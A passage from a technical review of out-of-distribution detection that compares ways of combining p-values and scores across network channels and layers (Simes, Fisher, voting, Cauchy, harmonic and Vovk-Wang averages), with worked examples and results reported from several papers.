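| 25% | 95.8% | 5.5 | 81.4% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 5.1 | 82.4% |
| 75% | 96.3% | 4.8 | 83.7% |
| 100% | 96.4% | 4.7 | 83.7% |

Discarding 90% of the channels lowers performance by 1.2 points, about as much as replacing Simes with Fisher over channels. Haroush and colleagues conclude that "the OOD signal is present across all channels", which is hard to reconcile with the evidence being concentrated in a few channels.

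A random 10% sample of a layer's channels would usually miss an abnormality confined to a few of them. If five of 512 channels respond abnormally, a sample of 51 misses all five 59% of the time. If only one is abnormal, the sample misses it 90% of the time.

However, a sparse signal that the sample misses in one layer might still be detectable across the whole network. Suppose five channels in each of 30 layers with 512 channels have the smallest p-value possible with 5,000 calibration images, and all the others are ordinary. The Fisher statistic would be about 233 with every channel and about 150 with the 10% sample, both far above 79.1, the 5% threshold for 30 independent layers. The sample misses all five abnormal channels in most layers, but where it includes one, Simes multiplies its p-value by at most 51 instead of up to 512. The subset experiment is therefore good evidence against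 a signal confined to a few channels in a few layers, but weaker evidence against one that is sparse in every layer.

The CIFAR-100 results are a separate reason to doubt extreme sparsity. The small calibration sets make the Simes test insensitive to a few abnormal channels in a wide layer, but MaSF still detected 89.7% to 98.2% of OOD images in the three ResNet-34 cases. Either many channels in the wide layers were abnormal together, or the narrower layers provided most of the evidence.

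### Sparse features, redundant channels

When several channels detect nearly the same feature, an abnormality in that feature can affect many channels even if most of the layer's features are normal. Suppose a layer's 512 channels form eight independent groups of 64 identical channels. An OOD image gives one group a p-value of 0.002 and leaves the other seven ordinary. The Simes value is (512/64) × 0.002 = 0.016. If the seven ordinary groups contribute their in-distribution average to the Fisher statistic, its p-value is 0.048 after calibration that correctly accounts for the identical channels. Simes gives stronger evidence here because only one feature in eight is abnormal.

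A random sample of 51 channels would contain about six from the abnormal group, and the Simes value would be about (51/6) × 0.002 = 0.017, almost the same as before. The chance of missing the group entirely is less than one in 1,000. This redundancy would explain both why Simes beats Fisher and why most channels can be dropped. Real channels are not exact copies of each other, but strong correlations between them would have a similar effect.

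Another result in the same paper fits this account. Haroush and colleagues replaced the Simes step with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a layer's channel means lie from the class average, taking into account how the channels normally vary and correlate. With Fisher over layers, this gave an average detection rate of 86.7%, compared with 91.1% for Simes applied to the same means. A version that estimated the correlations separately for each class averaged 74.2% and detected nothing in the three cases with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, probably because 500 images per class are too few to estimate them.

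Keeping a random quarter of the channels raised these averages to 88.2% and 87.5%. Most of the discarded channels evidently added more estimation error than information. But Haroush and colleagues chose the sampling rate that did best on the benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

Redundant channels can still differ in usefulness. *TSRE* (2025) assumes that some channels detect OOD inputs better than others, and rates a channel as more useful if its responses separate the known classes well. In preliminary experiments, Haroush and colleagues found no substantial evidence that selecting channels by how well they separate classes works better than selecting them at random. Both the assumption and the finding could hold if a layer has enough good channels for a random sample to include several.

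Adding up evidence from all channels can also work well, as in the detector of Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues. It keeps the channel maximum but sums the logarithms of estimated probability densities over the channels, as if they were independent. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it detected 85.5% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 79.8% for their own run of MaSF. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Simes, because their detector also measures distances to the nearest training images before it combines the layers. Their figure for MaSF is also far above the 32.4% that Haroush and colleagues reported for the same kind of network and data sets, so the two set-ups must differ importantly.

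### The ranking step as another explanation

Part of the advantage of Simes may come from avoiding an extra step, regardless of how the evidence is spread. When Fisher combines the channels, the detector first has to rank each layer's sum against the training images, which MaSF does not do.

This ranking discards information because it gives every layer sum above the largest training value the same p-value. The Simes value distinguishes more degrees of abnormality. In a 512-channel layer with 500 calibration images, it is 0.026 when 40 channels have the smallest possible p-value and 0.0026 when 400 do.

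New normal images may also rank as abnormal, because their channel p-values tend to be slightly smaller than those of the training images. Fisher adds up these differences over hundreds of channels, so a normal image could get an extreme rank in many layers. Calibration on held-out images would correct the false-alarm rate but could not restore the lost separation between normal and OOD images.

Two experiments would help distinguish these explanations. The first is to remove the most extreme 5% of each image's p-values in every layer, for normal and OOD images alike, and recalibrate. If only a handful of channels in each layer carry the evidence, the detection rate should fall almost to the false-alarm rate. If many redundant channels carry it, most of the evidence should remain.

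The other experiment is to rank the Simes values against the training images too, so that both channel rules go through the same steps. If Simes then lost its lead over Fisher, the lead would have come from skipping the ranking. Otherwise, the pattern of evidence across channels would be the more likely cause.

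## Simpler pooling and voting

Haroush and colleagues compared only the Fisher and Simes tests for merging layers, so their experiments do not show whether either works better than the voting or plain averaging that many other detectors use.

### Votes among layers

The simplest voting rule flags an image if any layer does. Suppose a network has 20 independent layers and the detector tests each at the 5% level. A normal image passes all 20 tests with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so the rule flags 64% of normal images. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the general false-alarm rate for m independent layers, each tested at level α, as 1 − (1 − α)^m. With 100 layers tested at the 5% level, fewer than 1% of normal images would pass.

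Requiring more flags lowers the false-alarm rate. The number of layers that flag a normal image follows a binomial distribution. With 20 layers each tested at 5%, the vote must require at least four flags to keep the false-alarm rate under 5%. The operator can also fix the required number of flags and adjust the layers' shared threshold.

| Flags required out of 20 | False-alarm rate with each layer tested at 5% | Layer threshold that makes the overall rate 5% |
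|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.0026 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.018 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0.042 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.071 |
| 10 | about 1 in 90 million | 0.30 |
| 20 | practically zero | 0.86 |

Correlation between layers changes these rates. If the 20 layers consist of five independent sets of four identical layers, the four layers in each set always flag together. The four-flag rule then has the same false-alarm rate as the any-layer rule, 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. To get the intended rate, the operator has to calibrate the whole vote on held-out normal images.

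A system that accepts an input only if every detector accepts it also uses an any-flag rule. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, studies software that suggests how a person could reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. Three anomaly detectors check that each suggestion resembles real data, and the strictest version requires all three to accept it. Each detector has a 5% false-alarm guarantee, but this guarantee does not extend to the three combined. The combined false-alarm rate would be 14.3% if the detectors were independent, and could reach 15% in the worst case.

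In one of Ali's two data sets, the detectors separately flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4% of real records with favourable outcomes, so together they must have flagged between 7.1% and 17.9%. In the other data set, requiring all three detectors to accept cut the share of cases with a usable suggestion from 92% to 32%. Most of this drop came from one detector, which alone cut the share to 34%.

A majority vote is less easily dominated by one detector. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) defines such a vote among whole detectors, each with a threshold set to flag the same share of normal inputs. Ties count as OOD, which matters when there are few detectors. If the detectors are independent and each flags 5% of normal inputs, a vote between two needs only one flag and has a false-alarm rate of 9.75%. A vote among four needs two flags and has a rate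 of 1.4%. *O2D2* (2021) applies a majority vote to 21 models that classify whether two texts have the same author, and withholds the answer if at least 11 models label the case undecidable.

### What a vote ignores

A vote records only whether each layer crossed its threshold, so a layer with a p-value of 0.0001 counts the same as one with 0.04. Suppose three of the 20 layers have a p-value of 0.0001 for image A, and four have 0.04 for image B. All the other layers have 0.37, so each adds about 2 to the Fisher statistic, which is the average for an in-distribution input.

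The four-flag rule accepts image A and flags image B. The Fisher statistic is 89.1 for A and 57.6 for B. Both exceed the threshold of 55.8, so the Fisher test flags both images, and it rates A as far more abnormal. Raising the layer threshold to 0.071 brings the vote's false-alarm rate to 5% but doesn't recover the information that the vote discarded. A still gets three flags and B four, so the vote's decisions don't change.

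### The smallest, largest and average p-value

If all layers use the same p-value threshold, at least k of them flag an image exactly when its k-th smallest p-value is at or below that threshold. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* varies the threshold to compute an AUROC, which is equivalent to using the k-th smallest p-value as the score. This score is the smallest p-value under the any-layer rule and the largest under a unanimous vote. The Simes test checks the k-th smallest p-value for every k at once, with a different threshold for each.

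A detector that uses only the smallest p-value doesn't account for how many layers have low p-values. If all 20 layers have a p-value of 0.01, it accepts the image because 0.01 is well above the 5% threshold of 0.0026. Fisher's test rejects the same image, with a statistic of 184, more than three times its threshold. A detector that uses only the largest p-value can accept an image because of a single ordinary layer. If 19 layers have a p-value of 0.0001 and the last has 0.9, it accepts the image because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.86.

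The average p-value uses every layer but barely responds to extreme values. Lowering one of 20 p-values from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the average by only 0.0005, but adds 9.2 to the Fisher statistic. For 20 independent layers, the average is approximately normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.065, so the 5% threshold is about 0.39. If the ordinary layers average 0.5, at least five layers must have p-values near zero for the average to fall below this threshold. The Fisher statistic reaches its own 5% threshold with only one p-value of 0.00014 if the other layers contribute their usual average.

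The threshold of 0.39 relies on the layers being independent. If every layer gave the same p-value, the average would equal that p-value and the correct threshold would be 0.05. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) computes a p-value at each of several layers of a language model, combines them, and multiplies the result by a constant that keeps the test valid under any dependence. Multiplying by 2 is enough for the average. The smallest of m p-values must be multiplied by m, which is the Bonferroni correction, and the largest needs no correction.

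### Averages of scores

Many detectors skip p-values and average the layers' scores. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) takes a weighted average of how well an input matches the known classes at each layer. DART, introduced in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), takes an unweighted average. At each layer, it measures how close an input lies to recent inputs it classified as normal, relative to those it classified as OOD. This score lies between 0 and 1, so no layer can dominate the average just because its values are on a larger scale.

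DART was tested with a network trained on CIFAR-100, with LSUN scenes as the OOD images and various corruptions applied to both. Single layers sometimes did better than the average across layers under some corruptions, but failed badly under others. Gaussian noise made the two kinds of image harder to separate in late layers, and blur did so in early layers. This supports using several layers when the corruption is unknown, but it does not show that averaging is the best way to combine them.

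*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the score of the most abnormal layer. With a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-100, this method's average AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 73.9% for a detector that used one fixed layer. The gain was largest for images of a single uniform colour, where the AUROC rose from 58.1% to 96.7%, but for LSUN scenes it fell from 75.1% to 72.5%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of using the most abnormal layer, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network together with the detectors.

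Wang and colleagues point out that scores from different layers have different scales. If one layer's score varies much more than the others, it will often be the maximum even for normal images. They reduce the problem by standardising each layer's features before scoring them, but the resulting scores can still differ in spread.

Standardising a score means subtracting its mean on normal images and dividing by its standard deviation. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) standardises two scores and adds half of the second to the first. Standardising does not change how each score orders the images, so each score's own AUROC stays the same. It also puts the two scores in the same units, which gives the weight of one half a clear meaning.

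Dadalto and colleagues point out that scores with equal means and standard deviations can still have different tails. If a score follows a normal distribution, about 3 in 100,000 in-distribution images lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. If it follows an exponential distribution, about 7 in 1,000 do, roughly 200 times as many. The two results count equally in an average of standardised scores, although their p-values differ by that factor of 200. However, a standardised score keeps growing beyond the calibration range, where empirical p-values stay at their minimum.

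Other rules discard some scores before averaging. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) runs one detector with several settings and describes a trimmed average that drops the highest and lowest scores. Trimming protects against a single unreliable score, but it also removes evidence that appears in only a few scores. If only two of 20 scores are abnormal and the rule drops the top two, nothing unusual remains. Another rule in the paper averages the highest scores if most scores are high, and the lowest scores otherwise. This resembles a vote but retains some information about how extreme the scores are.

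### Fourteen detectors on ImageNet

Dadalto and colleagues' comparison of 14 detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet covers most of these rules. The table shows the AUROC averaged over eight OOD data sets. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score on held-out normal images and divides by the range.

| Scale of the scores | Average of the 14 | Most abnormal score | Least abnormal score |
|---|---|---|---|
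| Min-max scaling | 89.1% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Standardised | 89.3% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| P-values | 89.3% | 88.5% | 86.5% |

The Fisher test reached 89.8%, Simes 89.2% and the best single detector 88.4%. Fisher was only half a percentage point better than averaging, which worked equally well with p-values and standardised scores. The choice of scale mattered more when the detector used only the most abnormal score, probably because long-tailed scores are then selected too often unless they are converted to p-values.

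If all 14 detectors use the same p-value threshold and the operator varies it, the last two columns of the p-value row also give the AUROC of two voting rules: flagging an input when any detector flags it, and flagging it only when all of them do. Both did worse than the average. The comparison does not include a majority vote, which requires more flags than the first rule and fewer than the second, but whose performance might not fall between theirs.

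Most of Fisher's advantage over the average p-value came from two of the eight data sets, textures (2.0 points) and photographs of places (1.0 point). Fisher was 0.3 points behind on two others. A few strong results have little effect on the average p-value, and on textures three detectors were well ahead of the others. The smallest p-value did even better than Fisher there, with 97.2%.

Combining detectors mainly protects against choosing a bad one. MaxCos, the best single detector on average, achieved 98.4% on textures but only 69.6% on the hardest data set, where Fisher reached 75.8%. With a large vision transformer instead of ResNet-50, the best single detector was one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 96.8% compared with 96.1% for Fisher. An operator without OOD examples would have had little reason to choose it, because it had been the worst of the 14 on ResNet-50, with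 69.6%.

The choice of detectors also mattered more than the combination rule. Dadalto and colleagues tried every subset and found four detectors that together averaged 91.4% on ResNet-50, 1.6 points above Fisher with all 14. This gain shows what a good choice could achieve, but they selected the subset using the OOD test data, so an operator should not expect to match it. Removing the worst detector did not always help.

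These results are little help in deciding how to combine channels. The study combined 14 complete detectors, many of which use the same final outputs of the network, whereas there are thousands of channels and each is a much weaker detector. The study does suggest that a plain average over layers would be a worthwhile baseline for MaSF. Haroush and colleagues did not include this average in their comparison of eight combinations.

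### The Gram-matrix detector's sum of deviations

GRAM adds up evidence from channels without using p-values. For each pair of channels in a layer, it multiplies their activations at every position and adds the products. This sum is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places. These sums form the layer's Gram matrix, and adding up each row gives one number per channel. The full detector repeats the calculation with powers of the activations.

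For each class, GRAM records the smallest and largest value that each number takes among the training images. If a new image's value is inside this range, its deviation is zero. Otherwise, the deviation is the distance to the nearest limit divided by the size of that limit. If the range is 2 to 8, a value of 12 has a deviation of (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5, and a value of 1 has a deviation of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

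The detector adds the deviations of a layer's channels and divides the total by the layer's average deviation on held-out normal images, so that wide layers do not dominate. It then adds the results over all layers. Like a vote, this score ignores differences within the normal range, but it grows as a value moves further outside it. A value of 80, for example, has a deviation of 9.

To find out which part of GRAM matters most, Haroush and colleagues built three simplified versions. All three add up the channels within a layer, convert each layer's sum to a p-value and combine these p-values with the Fisher test. The versions with deviations use the 5th and 95th percentiles as limits instead of the smallest and largest values. The table shows the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate over the same 18 cases as the MaSF experiments.

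| Number per channel | What the detector adds up | Average | Lowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram row sum | raw values | 54.6% | 0.2% |
| Gram row sum | deviations | 89.3% | 50.9% |
| Maximum activation | deviations | 91.7% | 57.0% |

Using deviations raised the average by 34.7 points, while replacing the Gram matrix with the maximum added only 2.4. Haroush and colleagues conclude that GRAM's success may depend more on its deviation function than on the Gram matrix. They attribute the deviation function's effect to putting channels on a common scale before adding them, which is also one purpose of p-values.

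The experiment does not isolate the effect of scale, because the deviation function also gives no weight to normal variation and counts unusually high and low values alike. In a raw sum, a rise in one channel can cancel a fall in another. This may help explain why, in all four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the version without deviations detected fewer than 1% of house-number images, when flagging images at random would have caught 5%. A version that standardised the channels before adding them would show how much scale alone contributes.

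The difference between the Gram matrix and the maximum is also small only on average. The maximum did better in 12 of the 18 cases, but the Gram matrix did better in all three cases with a ResNet trained on house numbers, by 13.6 points when the OOD images were CIFAR-10 photographs.

The last version and MaSF both use the maximum for each channel and Fisher for the layers, so they differ mainly in how they combine channels. Adding deviations gave 91.7%, compared with 95.3% for the Fisher test on channel p-values and 96.4% for Simes. P-values therefore have a clearer advantage over a simple sum for combining channels than they did when Dadalto and colleagues combined whole detectors. Different limits or a different deviation formula might narrow the gap.

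### Patterns across layers

Pooling separate layer scores can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two layers have standardised scores with a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. For a new image, one score is 1.5 and the other is −1.5. Each has a two-sided p-value of 0.13, and Fisher's formula for independent tests combines them into 0.09. But if the scores are jointly normal, the probability of a pair at least this far from the usual pattern is about 2 in 10 billion. No vote or average of the two p-values can distinguish this pair from two scores of 1.5, which would give the same p-values.

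*MM++* (2026) tries to capture such patterns by joining the features of several layers into one vector and measuring its Mahalanobis distance from each class average. This distance accounts for how features in different layers normally vary together, but it requires estimating a much larger covariance matrix. With three layers of 512 features each, the matrix has about 1.2 million distinct entries, and CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images for estimating them.

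Simpler ways of combining features before scoring them have had mixed results. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares averaging a text model's features over layers with adding up the layers' distance scores. Averaging the features worked better in five of eight comparisons and worse in the other three. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) combines several separately trained networks and finds that merging their features or raw class scores generally gives fewer errors than merging their p-values, possibly because each network's p-value has already discarded useful information.

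## Other rules for combining p-values

Fisher's test adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Most other rules also transform the p-values before adding or averaging them, and the transformation determines how much a very small or very large p-value counts. The rules also require different assumptions about the dependence between p-values.

### Stouffer's normal scores

Stouffer's rule converts each p-value into a normal score z, the number that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.64, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes −1.64. For m tests, the statistic is

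Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m) / √m

If the tests are independent and the global null holds, Z is standard normal, so a 5% test rejects when Z is at least 1.64.

In Stouffer's rule, a p-value near 1 counts against rejection as strongly as one near 0 counts for it. The rule combines 0.001 and 0.999 into 0.5, while Fisher's gives 0.008. Stouffer's rule therefore does badly on the sparse set of eight layer values used earlier to illustrate the Fisher test, where one value is 0.001 and the rest are ordinary. It gives 0.32, compared with 0.109 for Fisher. On the dense set, where all eight values lie between 0.08 and 0.20, it gives 0.0007, compared with 0.008 for Fisher.

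Magesh and colleagues describe an extreme case of this cancellation. If an OOD input raises one normally distributed score by 1 and lowers another by 1, the sum has the same distribution as it does for in-distribution inputs, so a one-sided test of the sum flags OOD inputs no more often than in-distribution ones.

When the evidence is spread evenly, however, few rules do better than Stouffer's. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) shows that it is the most powerful test for a pair of normal statistics that shift by the same amount. This holds even if they are correlated, as long as the divisor accounts for the correlation. With 20 layers and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of normal scores, the divisor should be 14.5 instead of √20 (about 4.5). With √20, a nominal 5% test would flag 31% of in-distribution images.

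### The Cauchy combination test

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a rule that tolerates correlation much better. It averages a different transformation of the p-values:

T = average of tan((0.5 − p) × π)

The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. Under the null hypothesis, each term follows the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has such heavy tails that it has no mean or variance. A p-value of 0.1 contributes 3.1 to the sum and one of 0.001 contributes 318, so the smallest p-value usually dominates the sum.

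The average of independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, and so is the average of identical copies, so the formula is exact when layers are independent or perfectly redundant. For cases in between, Liu and Xie prove that the tail of T is still close to a Cauchy tail. Their proof requires each pair of underlying statistics to be jointly normal, although the paper's title includes the phrase "arbitrary dependency structures". In *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021), Long, Li and colleagues relax this condition and show that six common models of dependence satisfy the weaker one. The approximation is best for very small p-values, so it is less reliable at the 5% level.

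The Cauchy rule gives 0.008 for the sparse set and 0.12 for the dense one, close to the Simes values of 0.008 and 0.19. Liu and Xie prove that the Cauchy rule has asymptotically optimal power when the evidence is very sparse.

Unlike Simes, the rule has the weakness that a p-value near 1 can cancel one near 0. For example, a p-value of 0.999 contributes −318 and cancels a p-value of 0.001. If the largest value in the sparse set were 0.999 instead of 0.95, the combined p-value would rise from 0.008 to 0.51. Empirical p-values can equal 1, where the transformation is minus infinity, so a detector using the rule has to cap them slightly below 1.

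### The harmonic mean

Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, proposed a less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction. The harmonic mean of m p-values is

H = m / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_m)

The harmonic mean p-value is closely related to the Cauchy rule, because tan((0.5 − p) × π) is approximately 1/(πp) when p is small. The harmonic means of the two example sets are 0.008 and 0.12, the same as the Cauchy results after rounding. But a p-value near 1, which adds a large negative number to the Cauchy sum, adds only about 1 to the harmonic mean's denominator, so it cannot cancel strong evidence elsewhere.

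The harmonic mean is slightly too small to use directly as a p-value. For two independent tests, it is 0.05 or less with probability 5.5%, and the excess grows with the number of tests. *Integrating comprehensive functional annotations to boost power and accuracy*, a paper on genetic association tests, explains Wilson's correction, which compares 1/H with the skewed, heavy-tailed Landau distribution. The correction formally assumes independence. *Haplotype based testing for a better understanding of the selective architecture* notes that the harmonic mean can fail to control the false-alarm rate under some kinds of dependence, but reports no large violations in its simulations.

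### Averages that are valid under any dependence

Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, wanted rules that need no assumption about dependence at all. They studied a family of averages with a parameter r:

M = ((p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p_m^r) / m)^(1/r)

M is the arithmetic mean when r is 1 and the harmonic mean when r is −1. As r approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which ranks images exactly as the Fisher statistic does. M approaches the smallest p-value as r goes to −∞ and the largest as r goes to ∞. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains that multiplying each average by a suitable constant makes it a valid p-value.

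The constant for the arithmetic mean is 2. To prove this, we score each p-value p as 2 − 2p/α if it is below α and 0 otherwise. A uniform p-value has an expected score of α, so the average score also has an expected value of α, however the tests depend on one another. If the arithmetic mean of the p-values is at most α/2, the average score is at least 1. Since the average score is never negative, this happens with probability at most α.

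No smaller constant would work. If two p-values add up to α whenever either is below α, their mean is α/2 with probability α.

The geometric mean needs a constant of e, about 2.72, which *Testing with p*-values* (2020) calls practically the best possible. The constant for the harmonic mean depends on the number of tests, m. It is 2.75 for three tests and 4.25 for eight, and approaches ln m only when m is extremely large. Without the constant, the harmonic mean of eight p-values could be 0.05 or less for up to 21% of normal images. The table applies the constants to the two example sets.

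| Average | Constant for eight tests | Sparse set | Dense set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value (Bonferroni) | 8 | 0.008 | 0.64 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.25 | 0.033 | 0.53 |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Largest p-value | 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

None of these rules rejects the null hypothesis for the dense set at the 5% level, because eight p-values between 0.08 and 0.20 are strong evidence only if the tests are at least partly independent. If the tests were near-copies of one another, the eight p-values would provide little more evidence than a single p-value of about 0.13.

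A related rule, which Vovk and Wang attribute to Rüger, multiplies the k-th smallest of m p-values by m/k. For the median, this factor is about 2. The rule is valid under any dependence if k is fixed in advance. The Simes value is the smallest of these products over all k, and choosing k after seeing the p-values can make the Simes test exceed its level.

### Five rules on the same layers

Li and colleagues tested several of these rules on a ResNet-18. At each layer, they measured the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest in-distribution image and converted it to an empirical p-value. They then combined the p-values across layers with Fisher's test, the Cauchy test and three versions of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The basic version is equivalent to the Simes test. The table shows averages over five OOD data sets.

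| Rule | CIFAR-10, detection rate at 5% false alarms | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, detection rate at 5% false alarms | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 75.9% | 95.8% | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Simes | 89.3% | 84.5% | 54.4% | 88.8% |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 97.8% | 58.4% | 92.8% |
| Fisher | 92.5% | 96.9% | 65.2% | 93.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of OOD images missed fell from 24.1% with the last layer to 10.7% with Simes, 9.5% with Cauchy and 7.5% with Fisher. Fisher again had the highest detection rate on CIFAR-100, by a wider margin. Haroush and colleagues also found Fisher better than Simes for merging layers.

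The false-alarm rates behind these figures may not be exactly equal. Li and colleagues describe the Fisher rule with the chi-square threshold for independent layers, which is too low when layers are correlated. They also report detection at "approximately" 5% false alarms. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and on CIFAR-10 it improved by only 1.1 points with Fisher and 2.0 with Cauchy.

The Simes figures are inconsistent. On cropped LSUN pictures, Simes detected 94.9% of the OOD images. If the false-alarm rate was 5%, the detection rate would be at least as high at every larger false-alarm rate, so the AUROC would be at least 0.95 × 94.9%, or about 90%. Li and colleagues report 85.9%. Either the false-alarm rate was well above 5% or they calculated the AUROC from a different score. The low AUROC is therefore poor evidence against Simes, and the detection rate is uncertain too.

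Merging layers helped much less when the scores came from class predictions. Li and colleagues tested this on MSDNet, a network with classifiers at five depths, trained on CIFAR-10. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the last classifier alone detected 49.8% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Simes raised this to 50.4%, Cauchy to 50.8% and Fisher to 51.2%. With the energy score, which is calculated from the raw class scores, Fisher raised detection from 68.0% to 70.9%. On images of house numbers, however, Fisher lowered detection from 45.3% to 41.5% with softmax and from 65.9% to 60.0% with energy.

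One possible reason is that all five classifiers learned to separate the same ten classes, so they tend to be confident about the same unfamiliar images. Feature distances may retain information that class scores lose. But the networks also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

### Nearest neighbours at every layer

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) uses the classes of an image's neighbours instead of their distances. At each layer, the detector finds the nearest normal images and counts how many belong to each class. A likelihood-ratio test compares these counts with the usual ones for the predicted class. If the network labels a photograph "cat" but its neighbours in some layer are mostly frogs and lorries, that layer gets a small p-value. The detector can also compute a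 p-value for each pair of layers, and it combines all the p-values with Fisher's method or the harmonic mean.

The same p-values can reveal adversarial inputs, images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. An altered image of a dog that the network labels "cat" should look unusual for a cat but fairly normal for a dog. The score for adversarial inputs therefore compares the merged p-value for the predicted class with the largest merged p-value among the other classes.

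Raghuram and colleagues compared the two merging rules only on adversarial inputs. They ran eight comparisons, using two attacks on each of two networks, with and without the layer pairs. Fisher had the higher average precision (a summary of how many alarms are correct as the threshold changes) in all eight, by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. They also tried testing all the layer statistics jointly, which accounts for their dependence, but this did worse than Fisher in every case. They suspect they had too few images per class to estimate the joint distribution well.

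In *p-DkNN*, Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) criticise this detector for assuming that the layers are independent. Raghuram and colleagues themselves call the assumption an apparent weakness of Fisher's method. But they set the detection threshold from the scores of normal inputs, so correlation between layers does not by itself raise the false-alarm rate. A smaller problem is that they use the same normal inputs to estimate the p-values and choose the threshold.

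Dziedzic and colleagues avoid the assumption by doubling the average p-value. Their detector, p-DkNN, reverses the usual roles of the hypotheses by rejecting an image unless there is significant evidence for some class. At each layer, t-tests check whether the image's nearest neighbours from one class are closer than those from another. The detector averages the p-values over layers and doubles the result, then averages over the competing classes and doubles again. Unless a doubled value is capped at 1, the final value is four times the overall average, so a 5% test accepts an image only if that average is at most 0.0125.

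This makes the detector reject inputs readily. A strict version rejected 10% of normal handwritten digits, although the network classified about 99% of them correctly. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore relaxed the procedure and gave the layers different weights. With thresholds that rejected about 10% of normal house numbers, p-DkNN flagged 62.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs. An older nearest-neighbour detector without proper p-values flagged 67.8%, and softmax confidence flagged 47.9%.

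The t-tests also measure whether an input is closer to one class than to another, while OOD detection requires knowing whether it is close to any class. An image can be much closer to cats than to dogs and still be far from both. The detector therefore uses a separate rule to reject images too far outside the region occupied by the predicted class. In a test on artificial data, where one group of OOD points lay well beyond a known cluster, this rule accounted for every rejection in that group.

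### A Benjamini-Hochberg test with a guarantee

Magesh and colleagues divide the Simes thresholds by two factors, one for dependence and one for the calibration set, to guarantee their false-alarm rate. With 11 scores, the first factor is 3.02, and the second is 2 in one of their calculations. A nominal 5% test with both factors is equivalent to an ordinary Simes test at the 0.8% level.

They compared their Benjamini-Hochberg test with a vote that flags an image when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. Both methods used the same scores, and the false-alarm rate was 10%. The test detected more OOD images than the vote in all 16 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. Its detection rate ranged from 94.6% to 100%, compared with 77.2% to 97.1% for the vote.

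Most of the test's advantage over existing detectors seems to come from combining different kinds of score, however. When Magesh and colleagues merged only the Gram-matrix scores of the layers, the test did little better than summing them. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other in all eight cases. With house numbers as the training data, the test was 0.2 to 3.1 points better. Including Mahalanobis distances and the energy score made a much larger difference. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet pictures, it raised the detection rate from 80.1% to 97.2%.

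### Merging layers of a language model

*Polysemantic Dropout* applies the averages of Vovk and Wang to two language models specialised in medicine, one that answers questions about eye diseases and one that analyses mental health. The OOD inputs are questions about COVID-19 and questions from medical entrance exams.

The detector measures how easily it can change the model's answer by disabling neurons. It finds the 30 most active neurons in a layer and switches them off five at a time. After each step, a second language model checks whether the answer still has the same meaning. The fewer neurons it takes to change the answer, the more abnormal the question. To get a p-value, the detector ranks this number among those for normal questions. It repeats the procedure in an early, a middle and a late layer.

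The table shows the AUROC for four ways of merging the three p-values, together with the best single layer and a majority vote.

| Rule | Eye model, COVID-19 | Eye model, exams | Mental health model, COVID-19 | Mental health model, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer only | 77% | 83% | 93% | 94% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 81% | 55% | 55% |
| Bonferroni | 67% | 79% | 93% | 93% |
| Harmonic mean | 76% | 85% | 94% | 94% |
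| Geometric mean | 80% | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| Arithmetic mean | 83% | 91% | 95% | 96% |

Rules that depend less on the smallest p-value do better. This suggests that the evidence is spread across the layers, although three layers are too few to say much about larger sets. For the eye model, Bonferroni did worse than the early layer alone, so adding layers with the wrong rule can make detection worse.

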